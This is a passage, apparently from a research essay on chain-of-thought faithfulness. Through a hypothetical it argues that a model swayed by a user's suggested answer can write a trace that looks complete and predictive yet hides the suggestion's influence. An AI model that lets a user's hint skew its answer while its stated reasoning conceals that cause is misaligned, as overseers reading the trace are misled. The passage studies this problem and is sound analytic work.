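A necessary trace also doesn't have to mention everything that influenced it. Imagine that a user suggests the answer 31, which leads the model to misread the desk as holding 7 loose pens. The model writes "4 × 6 = 24, 24 + 7 = 31" and answers 31. The answer may depend entirely on those steps, and the trace may make it fully predictable, which is one of the properties that Jia and colleagues ask for. A reader can find the misreading by checking the trace against the question, but this won't reveal that the suggestion caused it. To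 find that out, we would have to remove the suggestion and see whether the model still writes 7.
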